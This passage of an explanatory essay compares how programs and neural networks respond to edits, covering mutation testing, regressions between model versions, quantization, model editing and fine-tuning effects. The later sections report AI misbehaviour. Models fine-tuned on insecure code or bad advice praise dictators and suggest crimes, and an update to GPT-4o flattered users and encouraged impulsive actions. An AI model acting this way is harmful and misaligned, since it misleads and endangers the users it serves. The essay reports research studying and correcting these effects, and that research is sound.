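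In *TerpreT*, Gaunt, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2016) tested this idea on 12 small programming tasks. For each task, they described an interpreter whose unknown program consisted of such probabilities, and used gradient descent to adjust the probabilities to fit examples of inputs and outputs. If this worked, each set of probabilities would settle on a single choice, leaving an ordinary program. They compared this method with SKETCH, an existing system that uses logical reasoning to search through exact programs. The longer version of *TerpreT* (2016) gives the number of possible programs for each task.

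| Task | Possible programs | Gradient descent: successful starts with the best settings | Time SKETCH took |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invert every bit on a tape | 10⁴ | 100% | 3 seconds |
| Subtract 1 from a binary number | 10⁹ | 25% | 3 seconds |
| Add two bits and a carry | 10¹³ | 0% | 4 seconds |
| Look up an item in an array | 10¹³ | 90% | 4 seconds |
| Subtract 1 from every item in an array | 10²⁰ | 0% | 69 seconds |
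| Find an item in a linked list | 10²⁹ | 0% | 17 seconds |

SKETCH solved all 12 tasks. Gradient descent usually stalled at a mixture of choices that didn't correspond to any working program and that no single change in the probabilities could improve. In a separate test, the task was to recover a string of bits given only whether each neighbouring pair matched. With standard settings, gradient descent succeeded from every starting point with 4 bits, from 14% of them with 16 bits, and from none with 32. Gaunt and colleagues show that the number of places where gradient descent can get stuck grows exponentially with the length of the string.

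The save-and-fetch example shows why smoothness doesn't remove the difficulty. Let p be the probability of saving in X and q the probability of fetching from X. If a program that uses X for both scores ½, one that uses Y for both scores 1, and a mismatch scores 0, the average score is

½pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Its slope for p is 1.5q − 1, and its slope for q is 1.5p − 1. At p = q = 0.5, both slopes are negative, so a search starting there moves towards Y and finds the better program. At p = q = 0.7, both are slightly positive, so the search moves towards X and stays there. Smoothing helps a search that hasn't settled on X or Y, but a search that starts from a program already using X still can't get away from it.

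Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, also put programs in a smooth space, but to relate a program's structure to the shape of the space around it. They study Turing machines, simple theoretical computers whose program is a table of rules. A second machine runs the program by reading the table, and each reading has some probability of error. With three symbols and two states, there are about 34 million exact tables, which become isolated points in a continuous space of 30 dimensions.

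In the simplest case, each entry i of the table has one possible misreading, with a small probability wᵢ. Let gᵢ(x) be the number of moments, while the program works on input x, at which misreading entry i just once would spoil the answer. The probability of a wrong answer is then about w₁g₁(x) + w₂g₂(x) + …. Murfet and Troiani square this probability and average it over the inputs, which gives

H ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ × (average of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x)).

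An entry that the program uses ten times can do ten times as much harm as one it uses once, as with the instructions inside the loop of the price program. If misreading an entry never matters, H is flat in that direction, so a neutral change to a program corresponds to a flat direction in this space. If the program corrects single errors, it takes two errors to produce a wrong answer, so H grows only with the fourth power of the error rate. Murfet and Troiani argue that typical programs have many directions that are flat or that duplicate one another, but they support this with worked examples, not a survey.

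The result makes programs look more like networks, but it describes the programs near one that already works, not how to get there from one that fails. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) warns that a search in such a space may settle in "siren minima", where programs fit the examples less well but take up more of the space. It suggests reshaping the space by changing the programming language, much as Ray did when he designed Tierra's instructions.

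### Smoothness, pretraining or informed edits?

Smoothness alone doesn't make small changes useful. A network with random weights is as smooth as a trained one, but trying random changes to its weights finds almost nothing useful. TerpreT's relaxed programs were smooth too, and gradient descent still got stuck on most of them. Smoothness makes it possible to compute efficiently which way to adjust every weight, and large networks, unlike those small programs, turned out to be easy enough to train with that information.

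Once pretraining has produced a capable model, the search method used for fine-tuning matters much less. Gradients, evolution strategies and independent guesses can all bring out similar skills, because the model has already learned most of what those skills require. However, small changes mainly strengthen what a model can nearly do already. Gan and Isola's gains also levelled off with more guesses and larger models, so further progress may require moving farther from the starting weights.

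A program has no slope to follow, so improving it usually takes an editor that understands at least part of what it is changing. That editor's knowledge, however, comes from a network trained by gradient descent. A network can improve through many small changes that nobody understands individually, though the MIT group's experiments with GPT-6 Astra suggest that an informed editor may be able to improve weights too.

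## Is damage from a change easier to notice in a program or in a network?

Damage from a change is usually easier to notice in a program than in a network, because many faults stop a program from running and tests can check for an exact output. A damaged network usually still produces answers, but they are somewhat worse or different. However, some software errors stay hidden for years, and some damaged networks fail obviously.

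### Crashes and wrong answers

Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, distinguish crashes, which are errors in any program, from behaviour that is wrong only because it differs from what the program is meant to do. People have often never written down what a program is meant to do.

Many errors in programs are obvious. A compiler rejects an undeclared name and reports its line number. A crash usually leaves a list of the functions that were running, and an endless loop is hard to miss. But even in programs, wrong results can be more common than crashes, as they were in Schulte and colleagues' bubble-sort experiment.

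A network nearly always returns an output in the right form, whatever its weights. The main exception is a result too large for the number format, which becomes "infinity" or "not a number" and spreads through later calculations. Damage can also be obvious from the output, as with the models that printed only a new line after one bit flip. In other cases, someone has to judge the answers to notice the damage.

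Software errors can be just as hard to notice. In 2006 the structural biologist Geoffrey Chang retracted five papers because his laboratory's own software had swapped two columns of data, which inverted the protein structures it calculated. The program had run normally, and the error was discovered only when another group published a conflicting structure, five years after the first of the papers.

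### Planting faults to test the tests

If a faulty program still runs, its tests have to reveal the damage. Mutation testing plants small faults, called *mutants*, to check whether the tests catch them. Tests that miss a mutant would probably miss a similar mistake by a programmer.

Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale*, give an example from Google. A function creates an empty buffer, copies some stored content into it and returns it. The tests call the function but never check the buffer's contents. Because the tests run every line, a tool that only measures which lines are run finds nothing wrong. A mutation tool deletes the line that copies the content, and the tests still pass, which shows the programmer that they don't check whether the content was copied.

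Google had about two billion lines of code, too many to mutate them all, so its tool mutates only lines that a programmer has just changed and that at least one test runs. It makes at most one mutant per line and skips lines where faults rarely matter, such as those that write log messages. These limits reduce the number of mutants for a typical code change from 820 to 7. The tool shows surviving mutants to the programmer and the reviewers.

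Across 776,740 code changes, the tool made 16.9 million mutants, and existing tests caught 87.5% of them.

A surviving mutant doesn't always call for a new test. For example, creating a list with space for 16 items instead of 64 changes memory use but not the result. Google's programmers at first judged only 15% of mutants useful, but that share rose to 89% after the team added rules to suppress such cases. Both percentages are based only on the mutants that received feedback, about 3% of those shown.

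Planted faults are worth catching only if they resemble real ones. Petrović and colleagues, in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), examined 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google's programmers had fixed. For 1,043 of them (70%), at least one mutant of the faulty code would have passed the existing tests but failed the tests added with the fix. A programmer who had seen that mutant and written a test for it might well have found the bug.

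This judgement is in hindsight and assumes the programmer would have acted on the warning. The analysis also made every possible mutant, whereas the working tool makes one per line. This difference probably matters little, because in over 90% of lines with several mutants, the tests caught either all of them or none.

The team inspected 50 of the bugs that no mutant would have exposed. Of these, 23 did not resemble any obvious kind of small edit, including some mistakes in configuration or in the choice of algorithm. Some of the others involved statements such as "return", which the tool avoids deleting because the resulting program often fails to compile or loops forever.

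Newer systems use language models to write both the faults and the tests. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model plants faults similar to a past privacy bug, then writes tests to catch them. The system produced 571 new tests, and engineers accepted 73% of those they reviewed. Nearly half of the 571 ran only lines that existing tests already covered, so a tool that kept only tests that reach new lines would have discarded them.

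Becker and colleagues generate tests meant to pass before a risky code change and fail after it. They sent engineers 41 warnings, eight of which were about real bugs, four of them serious. The other warnings took engineers only a few minutes each, but they show that engineers can learn from a failing test that behaviour has changed, but not whether anyone wanted the change.

Tests written by a language model can also hide damage. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted faults that the projects' own tests missed in 145 past changes to three Python projects. They then had a language model write tests from the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of these tests required the faulty behaviour, and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. If a programmer later fixed a fault, the tests that required the faulty behaviour would fail,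 making the repair look like an error. The experiment assumed that nobody checked the tests before accepting them.

### Equal scores, different answers

Developers usually judge an updated network by its average score, which can hide a great deal of change. Suppose two versions each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, so each makes 100 errors. The number of questions that only one version gets right depends on how many errors they share:

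| Errors in common | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Total that change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 10 | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Both versions are 90% accurate in every row. If their errors were unrelated, they would both get about ten of the same questions wrong. As *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) points out, the change in accuracy is the difference between the two middle columns, while the share of results that change is their sum. Even the sum leaves out questions where one wrong answer replaces another.

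A *negative flip* is a question that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. Two 2021 papers introduced the idea, the first for image classifiers and the second for language models. Programmers call the same thing a regression, a term that *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) also uses for networks.

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) counted negative flips in five updates of open language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the share of previously correct answers that became wrong. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and GSM8K is the set of school mathematics problems mentioned earlier.

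| Update | MMLU-Pro: accuracy | MMLU-Pro: negative flips | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: negative flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5 to 3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Qwen2 to 2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

In the Llama update, 277 of the 951 correct answers on MMLU-Pro became wrong, and about 260 wrong answers became right. Accuracy therefore hardly changed, although more than one question in six switched between right and wrong.

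The MMLU-Pro figures are probably too high an estimate of how much reliable knowledge the updates destroyed. The models had to answer without working through the question, and the old versions got only 28% to 42% right, so some of their correct answers may have been lucky guesses. The negative flips were concentrated where the old model had been least confident. This pattern was weaker in mathematics and weaker still in programming.

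The updates also weren't all small changes. Qwen3 and Gemma 2 differ in size from the models they replaced, and Sheng and Lu didn't examine how far the weights moved in the other three updates. Their results show what users may experience when a supplier replaces a model, but they don't show what a slight shift in the weights does.

Developers can compare two networks question by question, as programmers run the same tests before and after an edit. This makes slight damage easier to detect. On 1,000 questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about two points, so a fall of one point could be luck. But if only ten results changed, all from right to wrong, luck would be a poor explanation. If changes were equally likely in either direction, the chance of all ten being for the worse would be 1 in 1,024.

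Preventing negative flips is harder than counting them. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* describes a way to teach an image classifier new categories while preserving the margin by which it favors right answers over wrong ones on the old categories, but this can make it worse at the new ones. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest tenth of questions back to the old model. In one case this caught 40% of the negative flips, but it can also replace the new model's good answers with the old model's bad ones. Only one of their three trials showed a clear net gain, of about three questions out of 164.

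### Compressed models that seem unharmed

Storing weights with fewer bits is a purer case of changing parameters, because it isn't meant to teach the model anything. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested five language models and found that accuracy fell by at most 3.1 points. The margins of error before and after compression overlapped in every case, and the paper concludes that a standard evaluation would not have flagged any of the models.

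But a model can be harmed even when the margins of error overlap. Storing the weights of Llama 3.2-3B, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in 4 bits lowered each model's score on all four tests, by between 0.6 and 2.4 points. It is unlikely that all twelve scores fell by chance, even though each drop is small enough to dismiss by itself.

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proposes measuring "correctness agreement", which tracks whether a model still gets the same questions right after compression. Such a measure is needed even for milder changes, since switching between two 16-bit formats can turn right answers into wrong ones, as described earlier.

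The answers most at risk seem to be those the model was already unsure about. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 4-bit storage disproportionately harms answers to questions on which the full model had low confidence. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) traces the damage in more detail in two *diffusion* language models, which can fill in several tokens at once. The decoding program normally finalizes a token only when the model's confidence in it passes a threshold, but sometimes it has to accept one below the threshold.

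The experiment stored both weights and activations in 4 bits, so it didn't isolate the effect of the weights. Among questions that the original models answered correctly, the compressed models got 0% to 4% wrong if none of these forced choices changed, and 28% to 29% wrong if five or more did. Correcting only the forced choices fixed about nine in ten of these errors, which is good evidence that the changed choices caused most of them.

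### Silent errors during training

A faulty chip can return a wrong result without any error signal, which engineers call *silent data corruption*. During training, the wrong result can become part of the weights. Comparing the weights with a stored copy doesn't reveal the error, because training is supposed to change them and nobody knows their correct new values in advance. Meta reported that silent data corruption accounted for six of 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model, though that count can include only the cases its engineers noticed.

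Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, ran the same training on healthy machines and on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent data corruption. They removed other sources of random variation. The errors in individual calculations were mostly small, but the models could still end up with different weights, and the loss sometimes jumped. The jumps are clearer evidence of harm than the different weights, because a model with different weights isn't necessarily worse.

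In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) report other signs, including "not a number" values and sudden increases in gradient size. Their method looks for suspicious weight updates and repeats the latest training step when it finds one. This worked on models with up to 1.3 billion weights.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that where an error occurs matters a great deal while the network is computing its output. The calculations that determine how strongly each token draws on the others were especially vulnerable. During the calculation of gradients, the size of the gradients matters more than where the error occurs. They repeated the most vulnerable calculations and added two other safeguards, which kept training close to normal on two models with roughly a billion weights or fewer but made it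 take 1.65% to 6.76% longer.

### Finding the damaged part

Software usually changes through a series of separate edits, which makes a harmful edit easy to find. If a test passed 1,000 edits ago and fails now, a programmer can test the version halfway between, keep halving the remaining range, and find the edit in about ten tests. A network update has no such list of edits, and restoring half of the old weights may produce a mixture that works worse than either version.

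Tests can also point to a faulty line. Tarantula, a method from 2002, gives each line the score

F / (F + P),

where F is the share of failing tests that run the line and P is the share of passing tests that run it. Suppose two tests fail and eight pass. A line that runs in both failing tests and one passing test scores 1 / (1 + 1/8), or 0.89, while a line that runs in every test scores 0.5. The method works because different inputs take different branches. In most networks, nearly every weight takes part in every answer, so nearly every weight would score 0.5.

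A language model is a stack of blocks, each of which adds its result to the numbers passing through. In *BitFlipScope*, Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) multiplied one block's contribution by factors from 0.6 to 1.4 and measured the loss each time. The loss changed little if the block was healthy, but if it was corrupted, the loss rose sharply when they strengthened its contribution and fell when they weakened it.

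This method identified the corrupted block in all eight single-fault tests on two Llama models. Switching the block off also repaired much of the damage. In the smaller model, one bit flip had cut accuracy from 61% to 3.2%, and switching off the block raised it to 51%. But Karamat and colleagues chose every flip for its large effect, so their results don't show whether the method can find a fault that makes a model only slightly worse.

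Comparing the damaged network with a clean copy revealed the exact bit that had changed. The search located the first block whose activations differed between the two copies, then compared only the weights in the affected part. This took about 17 million comparisons instead of 1.9 billion.

Accidental damage to stored files is about equally easy to notice in programs and networks. An engineer can record a *checksum*, a short number calculated from all the bits in a file, and recalculate it later. A single flipped bit changes the checksum, even if the flip has no visible effect on behaviour. But every deliberate update changes it too, so it can't show whether an update did harm.

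### What can be proved after a change?

Tests cover only some inputs, whereas a proof can cover all of them. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, but many particular edits are easy to reason about. For example, the earlier edit to the highest-price program made it compare the first price with itself. A number is never greater than itself, so the edit doesn't change the result for any list.

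Larger proofs are possible but take a lot of work. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system with about 8,700 lines of C, does what its specification requires. If a programmer makes an edit that violates the specification, the proof fails, and the software that checks it reports where. A correct edit can also break the proof, and someone then has to repair it.

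Damage is easier to check for in a network in one respect, because a network does a fixed number of calculations, always finishes, and has ReLU units that are each either on or off. Ignoring rounding, one could compare two ReLU networks by checking every combination of on and off units. For the one-unit network with its weight lowered to 0.99, the proof that its answers stay the same for whole numbers takes one line: 0.99x is above 50 only if x is above about 50.5, and the whole numbers above 50.5 are the same as those above 50.

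But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved useful properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks of this size by ruling out most combinations without checking them. They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in the worst case as networks grow, and language models are vastly larger than the networks they tested.

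The other option is a limit on how much a given change in the weights can affect the output. But such a limit can be far too weak to cover ordinary fine-tuning, as Chen and colleagues' guarantee for Qwen2.5-7B was.

Even with more computing power, checking a model would still require a specification. A programmer can define correct sorting exactly: the output contains the same items as the input, in order. Nobody has a comparable definition of a good answer that covers every question a user might ask. Proving that an updated model behaves exactly like the old one wouldn't solve this, because an update is meant to change some answers.

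Random testing can still give a statistical guarantee for both programs and networks. If a developer compares two versions on 3,000 randomly chosen questions and finds no negative flips (questions the old version got right and the new one gets wrong), the true rate of such flips is below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The guarantee covers only questions drawn from the same source, so it doesn't protect against someone who searches for the exceptions.

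## Which of the two can be changed in one respect without changing in others?

Someone who updates a system usually wants to change some outputs and keep the rest the same. *Control* here means making the intended change and no other.

Programs are generally easier than networks to change in one respect without changing in others, because a programmer can usually find the line that sets a behaviour and work out what depends on it. In the stopping rule described earlier, replacing 50 with 55 changes the answers only for 51 to 55, and a reader can see this from the code without running it. For longer programs, a programmer can use *slicing*, a method Mark Weiser introduced in 1981, to find the statements that can affect a chosen value and ignore the rest.

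The effects of a change are harder to predict when parts of a program share state. Suppose a shop's program stores the sales-tax rate, 20%, in one place, and the checkout, the refund code and a report on last year's sales all use it. If a programmer changes the rate to 15%, new customers pay the right amount, but someone who returns an item bought earlier for £120 gets only £115 back, and last year's figures change too. The programmer can at least find all three uses by searching for the name of the stored value, and then keep the old rate for old sales. No such search is possible in a network, because nearly every weight is used in nearly every answer.

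### Small, predictable and confined

The effect of a change to a program or network is *small* if the outputs change little, *predictable* if someone can work out beforehand which outputs will change and how, and *confined* if only the intended outputs change. Smoothness guarantees only that a small enough change has a small effect, so a smooth system can still be hard to control.

| Change | Small? | Predictable? | Confined? |
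| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The first weight of the four-weight network rises by 1% | yes, the output rises by 1.3% | yes | no, every positive input gives a new output |
| The stopping program gains the line "if x is 60, continue" | no, the answer reverses | yes | yes, to one input of 101 |
| Line 1 of the price program disappears | no | no, the result depends on what was in memory | no |

The four-weight network multiplies every positive input by 0.6, and raising its first weight by 1% increases that factor to 0.608. Changing the weight to alter the output for an input of 2 also alters the output for 3. The new line in the stopping program changes a single answer by much more and leaves the rest the same.

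The effects of a change are also harder to predict in a large network. An engineer can calculate how a small change in the weights will affect the answer to any particular question, but can't do this for every question users might ask. The random changes that improved a language model on one task tended to make it worse at others, and ordinary updates turn some right answers into wrong ones.

### Changing a single fact

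*Model editing* tries to change individual facts in a language model by altering some of its weights directly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, describe the main approach. To change how a model completes "The president of the United States is", researchers do roughly this:

1. They find the layers that most influence the answer.
2. In one of these layers, they record the list of numbers that reaches the weights at the last token of the subject, "States". This list is the *key*.
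3. They use gradient descent to find the list of numbers that the layer would have to produce for the model to give the new answer. This is the *value*.
4. They change the layer's weights so that the key produces the new value, while the keys from a sample of other text still produce roughly their old values.

A made-up layer with two inputs and one output shows why the fourth step is difficult. Its weights are 2 and 1, and it must handle three facts, with keys A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8) and C = (0, 1). The researchers want to change the value for A from 2 to 3.

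| Weights | A (should become 3) | B (should stay 2) | C (should stay 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original: 2, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Correct A and ignore B: 3, 1 | 3 | 2.6 | 1 |
| Correct A and protect B: 3, 0.25 | 3 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Compromise: 2.82, 0.76 | 2.82 | 2.3 | 0.76 |

No pair of weights gets all three right. In general, a layer with n inputs can give one key a new value while exactly preserving at most n − 1 other independent keys. The layers that researchers edit in Llama 3 8B have 14,336 inputs, and a language model meets far more than 14,336 different keys. An editing method called MEMIT therefore looks for the weights that minimise

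λ₁ × (squared errors on the new facts) + λ₂ × (squared changes in the old values).

The compromise in the table does this with λ₁ = λ₂. A larger λ₂ preserves the old values better but stores the new fact less exactly.

Changing a single fact in a language model usually works. In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues tested an early editing method, ROME, on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. After nearly every edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and it did so for about 96% of rewordings of the question. On questions about similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the model gave the true answer the higher probability 75% of the time, compared with 78% before the edit. A single edit therefore had only slight side effects, at least on the questions the researchers tested.

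An edit can also change too little. In 2023 Zexuan Zhong and colleagues found that edited models could usually state a new fact but often failed on questions that depended on it. For example, a model edited to name a new president may still name the previous president's spouse when asked who is married to the president. If a program stores the president's name in one place, every part that reads it gets the new name, so the shared state that caused trouble in the shop is useful here.

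### Thousands of edits

Facts keep changing, so a useful method has to make many edits one after another. Liu and colleagues made 10,000 in a version of Llama 3 8B. MEMIT calculates each edit without regard to earlier ones, while a newer method, AlphaEdit, tries to preserve earlier ones. AlphaEdit did much better, but both methods had failed after 2,000 edits. The edits stopped working, and the model lost much of its ability to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. When the researchers calculated all 10,000 edits as one batch, the edits worked and the model could still tell the reviews apart.

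To explain this, Liu and colleagues calculated how large the weights can become in the worst case. This limit grows in proportion to the number of edits if each edit ignores the earlier ones, but only with the logarithm of that number if each edit protects them. Size alone probably doesn't explain the collapse, though. AlphaEdit had already failed by 10,000 edits, and the logarithm of 10,000 is only about 20% larger than that of 2,000.

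They also derived a way to make edits one at a time and end up with the same weights as the batch method. If W is the current weight table, k the new key and v its new value, the edit is

new W = W + λ₁(v − Wk)kᵀA⁻¹,

where A is a running summary of all the keys so far. The term v − Wk is the gap between what the layer should produce and what it produces now. In exact arithmetic the match is perfect, but on a real computer rounding errors can build up from one edit to the next.

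Others have looked inside the model for what makes it vulnerable to edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that general abilities depend on the directions in which a layer's weights stretch their input most, and that repeated edits disrupt these directions. Protecting them preserved much of a model's general ability through up to 20,000 edits. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) instead traces the vulnerability to directions in which the model's activations normally vary very little, so that even a small edit is large compared with the usual signal. These directions also shift quickly as edits accumulate, so it would be hard to protect them by identifying them only once, at the start. Both accounts could be right, since one is about weights and the other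 about activations.

*KLOD* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models edited many times forget previous edits and get worse at reasoning and answering questions. According to the paper, this happens because each edit slightly shifts the probabilities of answers it wasn't meant to change, and the shifts add up. Testing after every edit kept the sorting program described earlier working through 250 random edits. A language model could also be tested after every edit, but the tests would have to cover everything else the model can do.

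### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Fine-tuning gives less control than editing specific weights, because the engineer chooses the training examples but not which weights change. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, where "misaligned" means harmful or hostile in ways the developers didn't intend.

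The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of eight questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the researchers fixed the 48 questions in advance but picked the eight afterwards, because those had produced interesting behaviour. The 6% figure is therefore the better guide to how often the model misbehaved.

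In one control, training on secure code didn't produce the effect. In another, the effect largely disappeared when the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security course. The model's behavior seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the code's purpose, and not just on the code itself.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI soon produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Training on correct advice in the same fields didn't cause it. When a user asked for ideas for making money quickly, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also made models misaligned, although it gave them only a score for each answer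 and no examples to copy.

Later studies have found the effect less uniform. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of their 12 open models became consistently misaligned after training on insecure code. Both had more than 200 billion weights. All 12 became consistently misaligned after training on reckless medical advice, which is closer in subject to the test questions, since many of those concern harm and safety.

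Whether a model becomes misaligned also depends on how much of its training data is bad. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health examples were wrong, but for code it took 75%. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that only one of six models trained on a half-and-half mixture of harmful advice and ordinary conversation became significantly misaligned.

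The effect can also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead lowered the rate to 0.5%, but that model was still more likely to write insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such repairs. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to repair the model almost at once, but most of this apparent repair came from a difference in response length. Once the researchers removed that difference, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair.

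The measured rate of bad behaviour can change a good deal with the choice of questions, threshold and grader, which is usually a second language model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out items on the same subject as the training data and compared most models with copies trained on good answers to the same prompts. Those copies showed almost no effect. Models with nearly the same overall rate could still differ widely in what they did wrong. They also note that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour in general, so that it refuses fewer harmful requests.

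### Why the effect spreads

Examples of insecure code specify how a model should respond to coding requests, but not to other requests. Many settings of the weights could fit the examples equally well and still produce different responses to other requests, just as many variants of a program pass the same tests. It is an open question why training settles on a setting that changes so much of the model's behavior outside coding.

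Wang and colleagues think the model learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning strengthens the unpleasant ones because they make bad answers more likely. To look for these characters, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Out of 2.1 million features, one they named "toxic persona" controlled misalignment most effectively. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters.

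Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, supports part of this account. He found a similar set of directions in a 14-billion-weight model before any fine-tuning on bad advice. When he removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions changed nothing. But the model then also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour. The broad misalignment and the narrow behaviour seem to use the same directions, at least in this model.

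Nadaf also had trouble reproducing the security-course control. In his runs, models fine-tuned on the code for a security course gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for models fine-tuned on the plain insecure code. The purpose of the code may matter less in a model of this size than it did in GPT-4o.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to a generally evil character. They measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning examples in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned model behaved worse on closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour across 12 combinations of model and data. Averaging the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reporting the layer that worked best make this correlation look stronger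 than it would for single questions. Still, it suggests that engineers could partly predict where misbehaviour will appear before they fine-tune the model.

Putting the same content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced the misalignment by 52.5% on average. This result is hard to explain if the model learns only the moral character of the examples.

It is also unclear whether engineers can teach a model a narrow lesson and stop training before the broad effect appears. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training. In five of the seven runs on insecure code that led to misalignment, they found an earlier copy that had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no significant misalignment. For medical advice they never found one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the size of the training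 steps while teaching a model risky financial advice. They found no run that learned the advice equally well with clearly less misalignment. These results suggest that stopping early helps when the subject of the lesson is far from the behaviour engineers want to protect, as code is, but does little when it is close.

Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unsettled. Each explanation is based on different models, data and training methods, so nobody has yet been able to compare them fairly.

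### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Emergent misalignment comes from deliberately bad training data, but an ordinary update can also change more than its developers intended. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring an older version three days later.

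OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

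Suppose, for example, that the main signal has a weight of 1 and each new signal a weight of 0.2. Adding one new signal leaves the main one with 83% of the total, and adding three leaves it with 62.5%. Testing each addition by itself would never show what the model does at 62.5%. Changes to the model's weights can interact similarly. In the second-order expansion described earlier, moving two weights by δ₁ and δ₂ together adds a term H₁₂δ₁δ₂ to the loss that neither change produces alone.

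The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests required before release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. It later concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch".

Restoring the old version took about a day and removed the whole update, including any real improvements. OpenAI could reliably undo the flattery by going back to weights it already had, but it had no quick way to remove only the flattery from the new ones.

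### Steering a model from the inside

Other research is more encouraging about changing one trait at a time. *Steering* adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations, like the push that Gröger and colleagues used in place of fine-tuning. This is equivalent to changing some of the network's constants, so it is a change to the network's parameters, and an engineer can strengthen, weaken or remove it.

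The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how researchers find a suitable list of numbers, called a *persona vector*, for a trait such as flattery. They collect activations from responses that show the trait and from responses that don't, average each group, and subtract the second average from the first. If the result is v and the activations are h, steering replaces h with h + αv. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. Engineers can also use v for monitoring, which can't have side effects on the answers because it only measures how far the activations point along v and doesn't change them.

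Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with their toxic-persona feature. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The effect was fairly specific, since strengthening the feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors. However, they chose the strongest setting that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less, so the experiment allowed a noticeable loss of quality.

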